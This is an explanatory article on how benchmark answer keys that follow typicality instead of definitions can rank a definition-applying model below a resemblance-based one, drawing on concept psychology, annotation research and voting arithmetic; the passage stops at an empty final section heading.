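# When benchmark labels follow typicality: how a model that applies a definition correctly can score below one that does not

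## What is a scoring inversion?

Researchers and developers measure AI models with evaluation sets. An evaluation set is a list of test items, each paired with a gold label, which is the answer the set's makers treat as correct. The gold labels together are the key. A model's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the key.

Some evaluation sets test whether a model has learned a concept by asking which items fall under it. If the people who wrote the answer key judged items by how closely they resemble a typical example, some of the labels will be wrong. On those items, a model that applies the concept's definition loses points for correct answers, while a model that goes by resemblance gains points for incorrect ones. With enough such labels, the worse model gets the higher score. "Scoring inversion" is a description of this reversal, not an established term. A search found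 no body of work under that name, and the relevant evidence comes from the psychology of concepts, research on label errors, diagnostic testing and psychometrics (the study of how tests measure).

### A key for six shapes

Suppose a model must decide whether each shape in an evaluation set is a triangle. A triangle is defined as a closed figure with three vertices and three straight sides, the definition used in *Intuitive nonexamples* (Tsamir, Tirosh and Levenson, 2008), a study of kindergarten children. One item is a long, thin scalene triangle. It meets every condition, but the person writing the key thought it looked like a splinter and entered "not triangle" as the gold label.

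Two idealised models take the test. The definition-follower judges every item by the definition, while the prototype-mimic judges it by how closely it resembles the prototype, the cluster of features that typical triangles share, such as a horizontal base and sides of similar length.

| Shape | Gold label | Definition-follower | Prototype-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle on a flat base | triangle | triangle (1 point) | triangle (1 point) |
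| Square | not triangle | not triangle (1 point) | not triangle (1 point) |
| Ellipse | not triangle | not triangle (1 point) | not triangle (1 point) |
| Long thin scalene triangle | not triangle | triangle (0 points) | not triangle (1 point) |
| "Triangle" with rounded corners | triangle | not triangle (0 points) | triangle (1 point) |
| "Triangle" with a gap in its outline | not triangle | not triangle (1 point) | triangle (0 points) |
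| **Score** | | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

We can also score the same answers against a definitional key, a second answer key worked out from the definition alone. The definition-follower gets all six right and the prototype-mimic gets three. The model that scores higher on the definitional key therefore scores lower on the gold labels, which is a scoring inversion. The gold labels do not have to be wrong on every difficult item for this to happen. The label on the shape with the gap is correct, and the prototype-mimic loses a point on it, but the order still reverses because the labels on the other two difficult shapes follow resemblance.

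The key is invented, but the shapes and the choice of wrong labels are based on what Tsamir and colleagues observed. They showed fourteen figures to 65 children aged five to six and asked of each, "Is this a triangle?" and "Why?" Every child rejected the square, the hexagon and the ellipse, and over 90% immediately accepted the equilateral and isosceles triangles. On the five less familiar triangles, including the long scalene one, no more than half of the children answered correctly. Only three of the 65 rejected the rounded "triangle", whereas about 80% rejected the one with the gap. The children were not annotators (the people who label data for evaluation sets), so these results show which shapes children often got wrong but don't give an error rate for a real key.

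### Why a poor example can be a full member

The wrong labels in the table come from treating two properties as one. The first is membership. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe the classical view, on which a concept has a definition: a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. In their example, a bachelor is someone unmarried, male and adult. Anyone who meets all three conditions is a bachelor and anyone else is not, so membership has no degrees. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, give "triangle" as a concept that a person could hold in this form.

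The second property is typicality, which is how good an example of a concept people take an item to be. Canaries and penguins are both birds, but people find canaries more typical because they fly and sing and penguins do not. Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that people rate an item as more typical the more characteristic features it has.

In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton describes a rule for sorting items by typicality. An item *x* belongs to a category when *s(x)* > *c*, where *s(x)* is how well the item's features match the prototype and *c* is a criterion. An item whose similarity is close to *c* is a borderline case, and an item far above *c* is a highly typical member. Similarity therefore determines both typicality and membership. An item far enough from the prototype is excluded no matter how many conditions of a definition it meets, which is why the prototype-mimic excludes the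 scalene triangle.

Psychologists have measured the approximate shape of the prototypical triangle. In *Adults and 5-year-old children draw rectangles and triangles around a prototype*, Kalenine, Cheam and colleagues (2012) asked 78 adults to draw one triangle each, with a pen and no ruler. Seventy drew an equilateral or isosceles triangle, allowing for small slips of the hand, and 74 drew one side roughly parallel to the edge of the table. After the researchers excluded three outliers, the two matching sides were on average 1.13 times as long as the third. The 68 five-year-olds tended towards the same upright, slightly tall shape, although nothing in the definition of a triangle favours it.

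This is typicality in its everyday sense, and a mathematician could reasonably object to it. *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality* (Walkington, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) points out that an equilateral triangle is mathematically unusual, with special properties that do not carry over to other triangles. The mathematicians surveyed kept the two senses apart, but the middle school students mostly did not. The everyday sense is the one that matters for the labels of an evaluation set, because familiarity makes a shape look right at a glance.

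Psychologists commonly took graded typicality as a sign of graded membership. If people find some items better examples of a concept than others, they reasoned, perhaps the concept has no sharp boundary. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this interpretation by running the standard experiments on concepts that plainly have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. They also included sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable.

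In Armstrong and colleagues' first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was of its category. The ratings were graded even for the well-defined categories, so people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. The second experiment measured how long people took to confirm that an item belonged to its category, and they were faster for more typical members in both kinds of category. In the third experiment, the researchers first asked a new group whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The group judged that categories such as odd number were well defined, but still gave graded ratings when they rated the items.

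So the same people can hold that oddness is all-or-none and still find one odd number a better example than another. These judgments are consistent because whether a number is odd and how good an example it is are different questions. Armstrong and colleagues found that the results fitted a dual theory, which separates a concept from the procedures people use to identify its instances, although they went on to argue that theories built from lists of features are too limited to describe mental categories in general. For someone writing an answer key, this means that "a poor example of a triangle" may be an accurate description of a figure but is not evidence for the label "not triangle".

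Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000), in *What some effects might not be*, challenged part of the 1983 evidence. They re-examined the response times and found that, among well-defined categories, only the larger ones showed variation in typicality ratings and an effect of typicality on speed. Even in those categories, how strongly people associate the item with the category explained the times better than typicality did. In a follow-up that controlled for association and familiarity, typicality had no reliable effect on response times in well-defined categories, though it did in natural ones. These results weaken the second experiment as evidence that people sort numbers by resemblance. They don't affect the use of the third experiment here, because the distinction between typicality and membership depends only on the graded ratings and the all-or-none judgement.

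### Why evaluators test on atypical items

The first three rows of the table don't distinguish the two models. Both get full marks on the equilateral triangle, the square and the ellipse, and would on any number of similar shapes, because the definition and resemblance to the prototype give the same answer. The models differ only on atypical items, where the two give opposite answers. An atypical item may be an odd-looking member, like the thin scalene triangle, or a non-member that looks like a member, like the rounded "triangle". Testing whether a model has learned the definition requires including some of these items.

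Teachers can also use harder shapes to check whether a child applies a definition consistently. Tsamir and colleagues interviewed a child who counted six points on a hexagon and correctly concluded that it was not a triangle. From that answer alone, he seemed to be applying the rule that a triangle has three vertices. But he then rejected a stretched pentagon because it was "a little squashed", without counting, and accepted a zig-zag figure as a triangle "even though it has a lot of points". These answers showed that he applied the rule only some of the time.

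The pentagon also shows a risk in choosing such items, because a shape intended as a lookalike is an atypical item only if judging by resemblance gives the wrong answer. The researchers drew it to suggest a triangle, with a horizontal base and an elongated outline, but about 80% of the children rejected it. Many did so because it looked too thin or stretched, so they reached the right answer by judging resemblance.

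Atypical items are also the ones most likely to be mislabeled. The classic evidence comes from everyday categories. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), Princeton undergraduates decided which items belonged to which categories, then did so again some weeks later. A separate group rated how typical the items were. Hampton recounts that people disagreed considerably with one another about the items with low typicality, and changed their own minds about them as much as 25% of the time. Such a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake, because everyday categories may have no definition to settle these cases, but where a definition does exist, one of the two answers must be wrong.

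The less typical an item is, the more often people leave it out of a category. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the probability of people calling an item a member followed its typicality along a strong threshold curve, with some systematic deviations that he traced in part to unfamiliar items. If annotators do the same with a concept that has a definition, their errors will favour the prototype-mimic. There is some sign that they might, since Walkington and colleagues note that even educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one.

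### Two problems that resemble it

Random mistakes in the key are a different and milder problem. In an invented set of 100 items, 20 of them atypical, the definition-follower scores 100 with a perfect key and the prototype-mimic scores 80. If 15 labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 12 fall on typical items and three on atypical ones. The definition-follower then scores 85. The prototype-mimic loses 12 points on the typical items and gains three on the atypical ones, so it scores 71. The definition-follower is still ahead, though its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 14.

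If the same 15 wrong labels fall only on atypical items, the definition-follower still scores 85, but the prototype-mimic now scores 95. The answer key is as accurate as before and differs only in where the errors fall, so an evaluator who knows just that 15% of the labels are wrong cannot tell which case applies.

The other problem is a model that really does rely on typicality. It may fail atypical items for that reason, and a correct answer key will rightly give it a low score. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) studied a related case, how multimodal language models (models that take images as well as text) handle geometric shapes. It examined the numerical representations that the models' vision components produce for each image. Triangles and squares formed distinct clusters, while hexagons, heptagons and octagons were scattered and overlapped. A nearest-neighbour check grouped the common shapes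 reliably but misclassified the rarer ones. This failure lies in the models and not the labels, since nobody disputes that an octagon has eight sides. However, the study concerns rare kinds of shape, so it does not show a model rejecting an odd-looking member of a familiar kind, such as a thin triangle.

A model that judges by typicality will do well on typical items and badly on atypical ones when the answer key is correct. A model that applies the definition correctly can show the same pattern when the key is based on resemblance. An evaluator who assumes the key is correct will conclude in both cases that the model has not learned the definition, and will be wrong about the second model.

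## Why do annotators' labels follow typicality, and when is that an error?

An answer key follows resemblance only if annotators judge by resemblance even when a definition is available. The mistakes about triangles described so far came mostly from kindergarten children, but some adults make them too, including adults who can state the rule they are breaking. A label that follows typicality is not always a mistake, however. Some concepts have no definition beyond how people use the word, and for those the annotators may be right and the proposed definition wrong.

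### Adults who know the rule still break it

In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, Lupyan (2013) tested how well adults sort items into categories with simple membership rules, using even and odd numbers, triangles, and grandmothers. For example, a number is even if its last digit is even, and a grandmother is a woman with at least one grandchild.

Some participants classified 798 as odd. Its first two digits are odd, but only the last digit determines whether a number is odd. Participants also often failed to classify scalene triangles as triangles. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798, although evenness has no degrees.

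A poll worker mistook 798 for an odd number and sent a voter to the wrong precinct. Election Law Blog reports that an article about the case inspired the experiments.

In the grandmother task, participants considered a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every eligible contestant had the same chance of winning. According to *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013), people tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren more likely to win than a 39-year-old with a newborn grandchild. Both women qualify, so their chances are equal. This task provides weaker evidence about labels than the other two, because someone could give the younger woman worse odds and still answer "yes" when asked whether she is a grandmother. But it does show typicality affecting a conclusion that should depend only on membership.

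The three tasks had 13 variants and 1,117 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*. Of these participants, 35 were undergraduates. The other 1,082 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They lived in the United States and India and varied in education. Dataset makers also use Mechanical Turk to collect labels, so these participants resemble real annotators far more closely than the kindergarten children do.

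To test other explanations for the mistakes, some variants added time pressure, some spelled the numbers out in words, and some coloured the individual digits. Lupyan found the same patterns with and without a time limit, at different levels of education, and among people who could fully state the conditions for membership, so haste and ignorance of the rule cannot explain all of the errors. Carelessness does not seem to either. Pacific Standard reports that when he asked participants about their wrong answers, only one admitted to a slip. Others said that some numbers were more even than others, or that equilateral triangles were the "trianglest".

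A dataset maker might take the common precaution of asking annotators to define a triangle before they label any shapes. Based on these results, that would screen out people who don't know the definition, but not people who know it and still reject a thin scalene triangle.

Pacific Standard and Barncard both describe the people who made these errors as a minority, though, and a contributor to the discussion on Minding the Brain's *the mind is not digital computer* (2013) notes that people are generally good at identifying even numbers, triangles and grandmothers. The departures from the rule are small but consistent. Most labels in a dataset built from such answers would be correct, and the errors would be concentrated on items like 798.

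### Why resemblance interferes with a simple rule

Lupyan's explanation is that people only approximate a rule when they apply it, and never fully set aside the details of the particular item. This explanation only requires that people represent 798 as more similar to odd numbers than 400 is, not that 798 look like an odd number.

*A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* supports part of this with response times. Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018) had English, German and Polish speakers listen to two-digit numbers and indicate whether each was odd or even. Earlier studies had found faster answers when both digits had the same parity, as in 48 or 73, than when they differed, as in 32 or 45. In the new experiment, whether the digits matched in parity also affected speed, after controlling for the number's size and how common its name is. So did other properties, such as whether the number appears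 in the multiplication tables.

The irrelevant digit therefore has an influence, but this may not come from a prototype of an even number, because the two digits might simply suggest conflicting answers. The re-examination of response times by Larochelle, Richard and Soulières, described earlier, is another reason not to attribute every such delay to typicality. For an answer key, it matters little which explanation is right if both predict errors on the same numbers. Response times are also indirect evidence about labels, since a slow correct answer produces the same label as a fast one.

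Relying on resemblance is often sensible. Barncard quotes Lupyan as saying, "If something looks and walks like a duck, chances are it's a duck." Suppose resemblance gives the right answer for 98% of the things a person meets in daily life. That person has little reason to stop relying on it. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 items in an evaluation set built to test a definition are atypical, and that the same habit gives the wrong answer on all 20. The error rate is higher because the makers of such a test deliberately collect cases in which resemblance misleads, then ask people who rely on it to label them.

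### The effect of the category's name

The wording of a labelling question may strengthen annotators' tendency to follow typicality. In *Words do not just label concepts*, Rissman and Lupyan (2024) asked English speakers to list members of broad categories. Some participants saw the category's name, such as "animals". Others saw a few examples, such as dog, cat and mouse, or a definition, such as "living creatures that roam the Earth". People who saw the name listed members that were more typical. The difference appeared in typicality ratings, in a computed measure of similarity between words, and in how accurately people could guess the category from the answers. It varied by category and was larger for appetizers than for animals.

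The same pattern occurs with a concept that has an exact definition. Rissman and Lupyan describe an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people drew more typical triangles when asked for a "triangle" than when asked for a "three-sided polygon", although the two phrases pick out the same figures. The phrases also led to different results in a timed recognition task and an untimed reasoning task.

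Lupyan and Bergen (2015) offer a reason in *How Language Programs the Mind*. A bark comes from a particular dog, but the word "dog" applies to all dogs. Through repeated use, the word becomes most strongly associated with features that are typical of dogs and help distinguish them from other things. People therefore tend to imagine a prototypical case when they hear a category's name, unless the context suggests a different one.

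The obvious question to give annotators is "Is this a triangle?", but the word "triangle" brings the typical shape to mind. If the effect carries over to labelling, annotators should accept more thin scalene triangles when the question is "Is this a three-sided polygon?" The experiments described here don't test that directly, since drawing a shape or listing examples is a different task from judging an item already in view. There is also evidence against a general effect of names. Rissman and Lupyan cite earlier studies in which seeing the word "fruit", for example, didn't change how similar people judged a watermelon and a strawberry to be.

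Even if it works, the new wording would not remove every error. The "triangle" with rounded corners still appears to have three sides, and an annotator will reject it only if they remember that the sides of a polygon are straight. Asking about each condition separately, a remedy discussed later, would address this more directly. Showing a thin scalene triangle as an example in the instructions can also help, because it gives annotators a reason not to compare every shape with an equilateral triangle.

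### What a majority vote does

Dataset makers often collect several labels for each item and use the most common one as the gold label. Whether this corrects errors based on typicality depends on how many annotators make them.

Suppose five annotators label an item, and each has the same probability *p* of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are. The probability of that is

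10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* = 0.3 this comes to 16.3%, so voting removes nearly half of the errors. With *p* = 0.6 it comes to 68.3%, so the voted label is wrong more often than a single annotator's. The same calculation gives the following error rates for panels of other sizes.

| One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
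| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

When fewer than half of annotators make an error, adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable. For example, if only a minority take 798 for an odd number, a large enough panel will almost always label it correctly. But when more than half make the error, adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions.

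That conclusion applies to individual items, and an average over many items can hide those that most annotators get wrong. If annotators err 30% of the time on each of ten atypical items, a majority vote of five reduces the error rate to 16.3%. But if they err 5% of the time on five of the items and 55% of the time on the other five, the average is still 30%, and voting reduces it only to 29.7%. Voting almost eliminates the errors on the easier five but raises the rate on the harder five to 59.3%. Knowing that a minority of all answers were wrong is therefore not enough to predict the effect of voting.

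Voting can also make an answer key more accurate while making its remaining errors more one-sided. Suppose 80 of 100 items are typical, and an annotator mislabels 10% of those through ordinary slips and 60% of the 20 atypical items. A single annotator would make about 20 errors, eight on typical items and 12 on atypical ones. A majority vote of five annotators would leave fewer than one error on the typical items but almost 14 on the atypical ones. Overall accuracy improves because total errors fall from 20 to about 14, but the share of errors that fall on atypical items rises from 60% to 95%.

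The assumption of independence also needs checking, because some people may be more prone than others to errors based on typicality. Lupyan found that beliefs such as "400 is more even than 798" predicted how a person thought about other categories, including grandmothers. In the extreme case, 30% of the available annotators would always go by resemblance and the other 70% would always apply the definition.

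If a dataset maker draws a new panel of five for each item, on average 16.3% of the atypical items get the wrong label, which is about three in a set with 20 such items. If the same five people label the whole set, the average is still 16.3%, but there is a 16.3% chance that at least three of them go by resemblance and all 20 labels are wrong. Otherwise all 20 are right. Real annotators will be less consistent than this, but a small fixed panel carries some of the same risk.

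Hampton's threshold rule explains what a voted key measures when every annotator judges by resemblance. Annotators differ in how similar to the prototype an item must be for them to accept it. If they agree on how similar each item is, a panel with an odd number of members accepts an item exactly when its similarity is above the members' median threshold. Voting therefore evens out differences in strictness, but the panel still judges by resemblance, as the prototype-mimic does.

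### Which concepts could produce majority errors?

A majority of annotators is unlikely to get a number's parity wrong, because nearly everyone learns the same rule and checking the last digit takes only a moment. Majority errors are more likely when a word's everyday use differs from the definition being tested, because annotators can then agree on a label that contradicts the definition.

In the study by Tsamir, Tirosh and Levenson, for example, 62 of the 65 children accepted the "triangle" with rounded corners. If five children who erred at that rate voted on the figure, the majority would accept it more than 99.9% of the time. Adults may do better, but many road signs that people call triangular have rounded corners, so most adults might well accept the figure too.

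Labels that require specialist knowledge have the same problem. In botany a banana is a berry and a strawberry is not. Annotators who know only the everyday meaning would probably get both wrong, and adding more annotators with the same knowledge would not help. A project's own definition carries a similar risk if it uses a familiar word in an unusual sense, because an annotator who reads it once and then labels hundreds of items may drift back to the ordinary meaning.

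Lookalike non-members may be especially prone to majority errors when the feature that excludes them is small, such as a rounded corner that leaves the overall shape intact. But a missing feature can also be conspicuous, as the gap in the outline was for most of the children. It is hard to predict from the definition alone which items will produce majority errors.

### When typicality may be part of the meaning

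One could object to the examples of the banana and the road sign. If nearly all competent speakers call a rounded sign a triangle, perhaps the word includes rounded signs in ordinary English. The annotators would then be right, and the evaluator would be wrong to hold them to the geometric definition. Lupyan's theory seems to strengthen this objection, because if even people's concepts of odd numbers and triangles are graded, a sharp definition may not describe anyone's concept.

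Part of the reply is that how people represent a concept is a separate question from what counts as applying it correctly. Lupyan himself calls the answers about 798 errors, and he can do so because the rule for even numbers determines which answers are right, however people think about even numbers. The voter's precinct depended on whether 798 was even, regardless of how even it seemed to the poll worker. But this reply only works where something other than usage determines the correct answer.

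In a chapter on everyday concepts, Hampton writes that many may appear to depend on similarity, but that others, including natural kinds and logical or mathematical concepts, may be built differently. He proposes ranking concepts by their sources of validation, which can be understood as what a person would appeal to to show that a concept applies. It is useful to separate four kinds of concept in an evaluation set on this basis.

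For formal concepts such as even number and geometric triangle, mathematics settles what counts as a member. A thin scalene triangle satisfies every theorem about triangles in general, including that the angles add up to 180 degrees, while a figure with rounded corners doesn't have three angles to add up. A label that rejects the scalene triangle and accepts the rounded figure is wrong as an answer to a question about geometry, no matter how many people agree with it. It is also wrong by the annotators' own standard if they accept the definition, as many of Lupyan's participants did.

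Even in geometry, an evaluator may need to choose between definitions. Some textbooks define a trapezoid as a quadrilateral with exactly one pair of parallel sides, and others require at least one. A parallelogram is a trapezoid only under the second definition. An annotator who labels a parallelogram "not a trapezoid" might be comparing it to a typical trapezoid or might have learned the stricter definition, and an evaluator can't tell which from the label alone. If the evaluation set doesn't state its definition, the evaluator has no basis for calling that label an error.

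**Stipulated concepts** are those whose membership is set by a law, a contest's rules or a project's codebook (the written instructions for annotators). A 39-year-old with a grandchild is eligible for a grandmothers' contest because the organisers made having a grandchild the condition for entry. Stipulated categories can differ greatly from typical ones. US federal rules classed a three-wheeled vehicle designed by Elio Motors as a motorcycle because it did not have four wheels. The company used the less strict emission standards for motorcycles, but also sought exemptions from motorcycle licence and helmet requirements, arguing that the vehicle was really a car.

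An annotator who labelled it a "car" rather than a "motorcycle" under those federal rules would have made an error, although "car" might be the better answer to a question about what the vehicle resembles. But codebooks have gaps. One might define a toxic comment as one that contains an insult, without saying what counts as an insult. Annotators then have to rely on the everyday meaning of "insult", and the codebook cannot settle some of their disagreements.

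**Natural kinds** are categories that people take to reflect real divisions in nature, such as gold or mammals. A dolphin resembles a fish, but biologists classify it as a mammal because of its ancestry and anatomy. People often accept that experts can correct them about these categories, so a majority of annotators can be wrong here too. But the definitions depend on scientific knowledge, which can change, and biologists sometimes disagree about where to draw a boundary.

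The kind of concept affects whether an answer can be called an error. *Is the dolphin a fish?* describes an experiment by Gastgeb, Strauss and Minshew in which autistic and non-autistic adolescents were both slower and made more errors on atypical items, whether the category was natural, such as animals, or artificial, such as furniture. Zoology can support calling an answer about an animal wrong. No comparable science exists for furniture, so whether an answer about furniture is an error depends on the answer key the researchers chose.

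For vague everyday concepts such as furniture or sport, usage may be the only standard for what counts. When McCloskey and Glucksberg asked undergraduates the same questions twice, their answers about low-typicality items changed at most 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The results are therefore consistent with stable disagreement between people as well as with individual uncertainty. If half of competent speakers count a rug as furniture and half do not, neither group has made a mistake, and a single gold label hides the disagreement.

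The evaluator's definition can be at fault. Suppose a codebook defines furniture as "movable objects that equip a room", and a model using that definition counts a television as furniture. If most speakers would disagree, the model has correctly applied a poor definition. If the evaluation is meant to measure ordinary usage, it is fair to mark that answer wrong and to give a higher score to a model that labels by typicality.

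A label based on typicality can be wrong even when the concept is vague. A milking stool is an unusual piece of furniture, but few people would seriously doubt that it is one, whereas a rug is a borderline case in Hampton's sense. An annotator who rejected the stool because a sofa is a better example would be mistaking low typicality for doubtful membership.

Some words belong to more than one of these groups. A tomato is a fruit in botany and usually a vegetable in cooking. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court decided that it counted as a vegetable under a tariff law, because the law used the words in their ordinary sense. If an evaluation set contains the question "Is a tomato a fruit?" with no further context, nobody can say which label is wrong.

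### Separating errors from legitimate disagreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, dataset makers want annotators to give their own judgements, so that the data capture a range of views. In prescriptive labelling, they want all annotators to apply one view consistently, usually the one set out in the instructions. The paper recommends that dataset makers explicitly choose one.

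An annotator who rejects the thin scalene triangle provides useful data if the task is to record which shapes people regard as triangles, but makes an error if the task is to apply the geometric definition. A problem arises when a dataset maker collects descriptive labels, by asking "Is this a triangle?" without further instructions, and an evaluator later uses them to test whether a model applies the definition correctly. The rejections are then errors in the answer key, even though the annotators did what they were asked.

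*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' reasons to separate legitimate variation from error in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators first gave labels and explained them, then judged whether each explanation supported its label. Disagreement between two labels is legitimate variation if both have valid reasons, while a label given for invalid reasons is an error.

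Asking annotators for reasons would help with the shapes, because "it has a gap" and "it looks too thin" are very different grounds for rejecting a triangle. But reviewers who share the annotators' prototype may accept "it looks too thin" as a good reason. Lupyan's participants mostly stood by their answers when asked about them, so asking annotators to reconsider does not guarantee that they will correct their errors. For a concept with a definition, reviewers need to check each reason against the definition, not just against their own sense of what is plausible.

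A label that follows typicality is therefore an error only if it contradicts a definition that the benchmark's makers claim to test. An evaluator first needs to check the task instructions or the accompanying paper for what the makers say the benchmark measures. If they claim to test a definition, and that definition gives a clear answer for the item, a gold label that disagrees is an error even if every annotator chose it. If the definition leaves the case open, the label may be one of several acceptable answers. If the makers claim only to record how people use a word, a label isn't wrong just because it departs from the definition, though it can still be wrong because an annotator misread the question or clicked the wrong answer by accident.

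By this criterion, "triangle" is the wrong gold label for the rounded figure in a geometry test, but it may be the right one in a test of everyday English. If the makers never said which kind of test they were building, an evaluator can report that the label conflicts with the geometric definition but cannot yet call it a mistake.

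## When does the definition-follower score lower?

Suppose a benchmark's makers claim to test a definition, but some of their gold labels contradict it. Whether the definition-follower scores below the prototype-mimic depends on how many of the wrong labels fall on items where the two models disagree. The derivations and invented examples here are elementary arithmetic, not published findings. Work in statistics and medical testing helps show when the assumptions behind these derivations and examples hold.

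### The reversal condition

On a test made of yes/no items, if both models give the same answer to an item, either both match the gold label or neither does, so the item adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If they give different answers, exactly one of them matches the gold label. The difference in scores therefore comes entirely from the items the two models answer differently, called the disagreement set.

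Let *s* be the disagreement set's share of the test, and let *q* be the fraction of it on which the gold label matches the prototype-mimic. The definition-follower's lead is

*s*(1 − *q*) − *sq* = *s*(1 − 2*q*).

The definition-follower's lead is negative whenever *q* is above one half. The two idealised models disagree on exactly the atypical items, so *q* is the fraction of those items with wrong labels. In the six-shape test, three of the six items were atypical and two of those three had wrong labels, so the lead was ½ × (1 − 4/3), or minus one sixth, which is a loss of one point out of six.

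The share *s* of atypical items affects the size of the lead but not which model is ahead, so the definition-follower can score lower even when the key is very accurate. If 50 of 1,000 items are atypical, 26 wrong labels among them are enough. The key is then right on 97.4% of all items, and the definition-follower scores 97.4% while the prototype-mimic scores 97.6%.

Wrong labels on typical items lower both models' scores equally, so they don't change the gap between them. The definition-follower scores lower only if more than half of the labels on atypical items are wrong. This can happen when most annotators judge by resemblance, as they might with a rounded "triangle".

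### A test of 1,000 items

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 items are atypical and that the gold labels follow typicality on 140 of them, so *q* is 0.7. The gold labels on the 800 typical items are all correct. The definition-follower matches the gold labels on those 800 items and on the 60 atypical items that are labeled correctly. The prototype-mimic matches them on the same 800 items and on the other 140 atypical ones.

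An evaluator might respond by adding atypical items, since only these distinguish the models. The table compares the original test with one in which half the items are atypical and *q* is still 0.7.

| | 200 atypical: gold labels | 200 atypical: definitional key | 500 atypical: gold labels | 500 atypical: definitional key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition-follower | 86% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Prototype-mimic | 94% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
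| Definition-follower's lead | −8 points | +20 points | −20 points | +50 points |

The extra items widen the definition-follower's true lead, measured by the definitional key, from 20 points to 50, as the evaluator wanted. But they also widen its misleading deficit on the gold labels from 8 points to 20.

A significance test would not reveal the problem. McNemar's test, a common way to compare two classifiers on the same items, is based on how their disagreements split. Here the prototype-mimic is scored correct on 140 of the disagreements and the definition-follower on 60. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. The evaluator could correctly conclude that the prototype-mimic's lead is not due to chance and still be wrong about which model applies the definition.

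*Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* shows that a generalised McNemar's test gives reliable confidence measures for ranking two classifiers without fully reliable labels, assuming a reference classifier that is better than random. The key in the example is right on 86% of all items, but on only 30% of the items where the two models disagree, which is worse than chance. Only those items decide the order, so an inversion can be ruled out only if the key beats chance on them.

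### Models that use the definition some of the time

Real models are unlikely to be as consistent as these two. Consider a mixed model that applies the definition on a fraction *w* of the atypical items and goes by resemblance on the rest. Suppose also that whether it applies the definition to an item has nothing to do with whether the item's label is wrong. Its score on the atypical items is then

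*w*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *w*)*q* = *q* − *w*(2*q* − 1).

When *q* is above one half, this falls as *w* rises. The scores on the whole original 1,000-item test are as follows:

| Share of atypical items on which the model uses the definition | Score by the definitional key | Score on the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 25% | 85% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 95% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 86% |

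For every five points of real improvement, the model's score on the gold labels falls by two points. The inversion would therefore occur even without a perfect definition-follower, for example between two versions of the same model, one of which uses the definition slightly more often.

The decline is steady only because of the assumption about which items the model gets right. Annotators and models may find the same items easy. Suppose a model first learns to apply the definition to the 60 atypical items that the annotators labelled correctly. Its definitional score rises from 80% to 86%, and its gold score rises from 94% to 100% because it now makes exactly the annotators' mistakes. The only items left to learn are the 140 with wrong labels, so its gold score falls to 86% as it learns them.

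### Random and systematic errors

Suppose instead that every label has the same probability *e* of being flipped to the wrong answer. An item that only the better model answers correctly then adds a point to its lead with probability 1 − *e* and subtracts one with probability *e*, for an average gain of 1 − 2*e* points. An item that only the other model answers correctly reduces the lead by the same amount on average, so the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by (1 − 2*e*).

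This is why evenly spread errors only shrank the lead in the earlier 100-item example. The expected lead reaches zero only when *e* is one half, so random flips below that rate cannot reverse the expected order. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter on learning from examples with faulty labels, notes that at a rate of one half every training label is the outcome of a fair coin toss and gives no information about the concept.

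Random label errors can reverse the two models' ranking in a small test. If there are ten atypical items and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, more than half the labels will be wrong about 17% of the time. With 200 atypical items, the chance is below 1%.

Random errors may also be more common on atypical items, because those are harder. But even if annotators guessed on all of them, *q* would be about one half and the two models would tie. Annotators have to do worse than guess to push *q* reliably above one half. They do so when they judge by resemblance, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

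The distinction changes what more labels can achieve. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that when a fixed number of noisy labels is used to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to collect one label for each of many items, rather than take a majority vote over several labels for each of fewer items.

For example, suppose a budget buys 5,000 labels, a fifth of the items are atypical, and 30% of annotators err on each atypical item. With one label on each of 5,000 items, the definition-follower has an expected lead of 8 points. With five labels on each of 1,000 items, the expected lead is 13.5 points, because majority voting reduces the error rate on atypical items to 16.3%. But the smaller lead is less likely to be a fluke because it comes from five times as many items. It is about 13 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), compared with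 10 times for the larger lead.

If 60% of annotators err on the atypical items, both plans wrongly rank the prototype-mimic higher, by about 4 points with single labels and about 7 with voted labels. A bigger budget would only make the evaluator more confident in that ranking.

### How far a flawed key can move a lead

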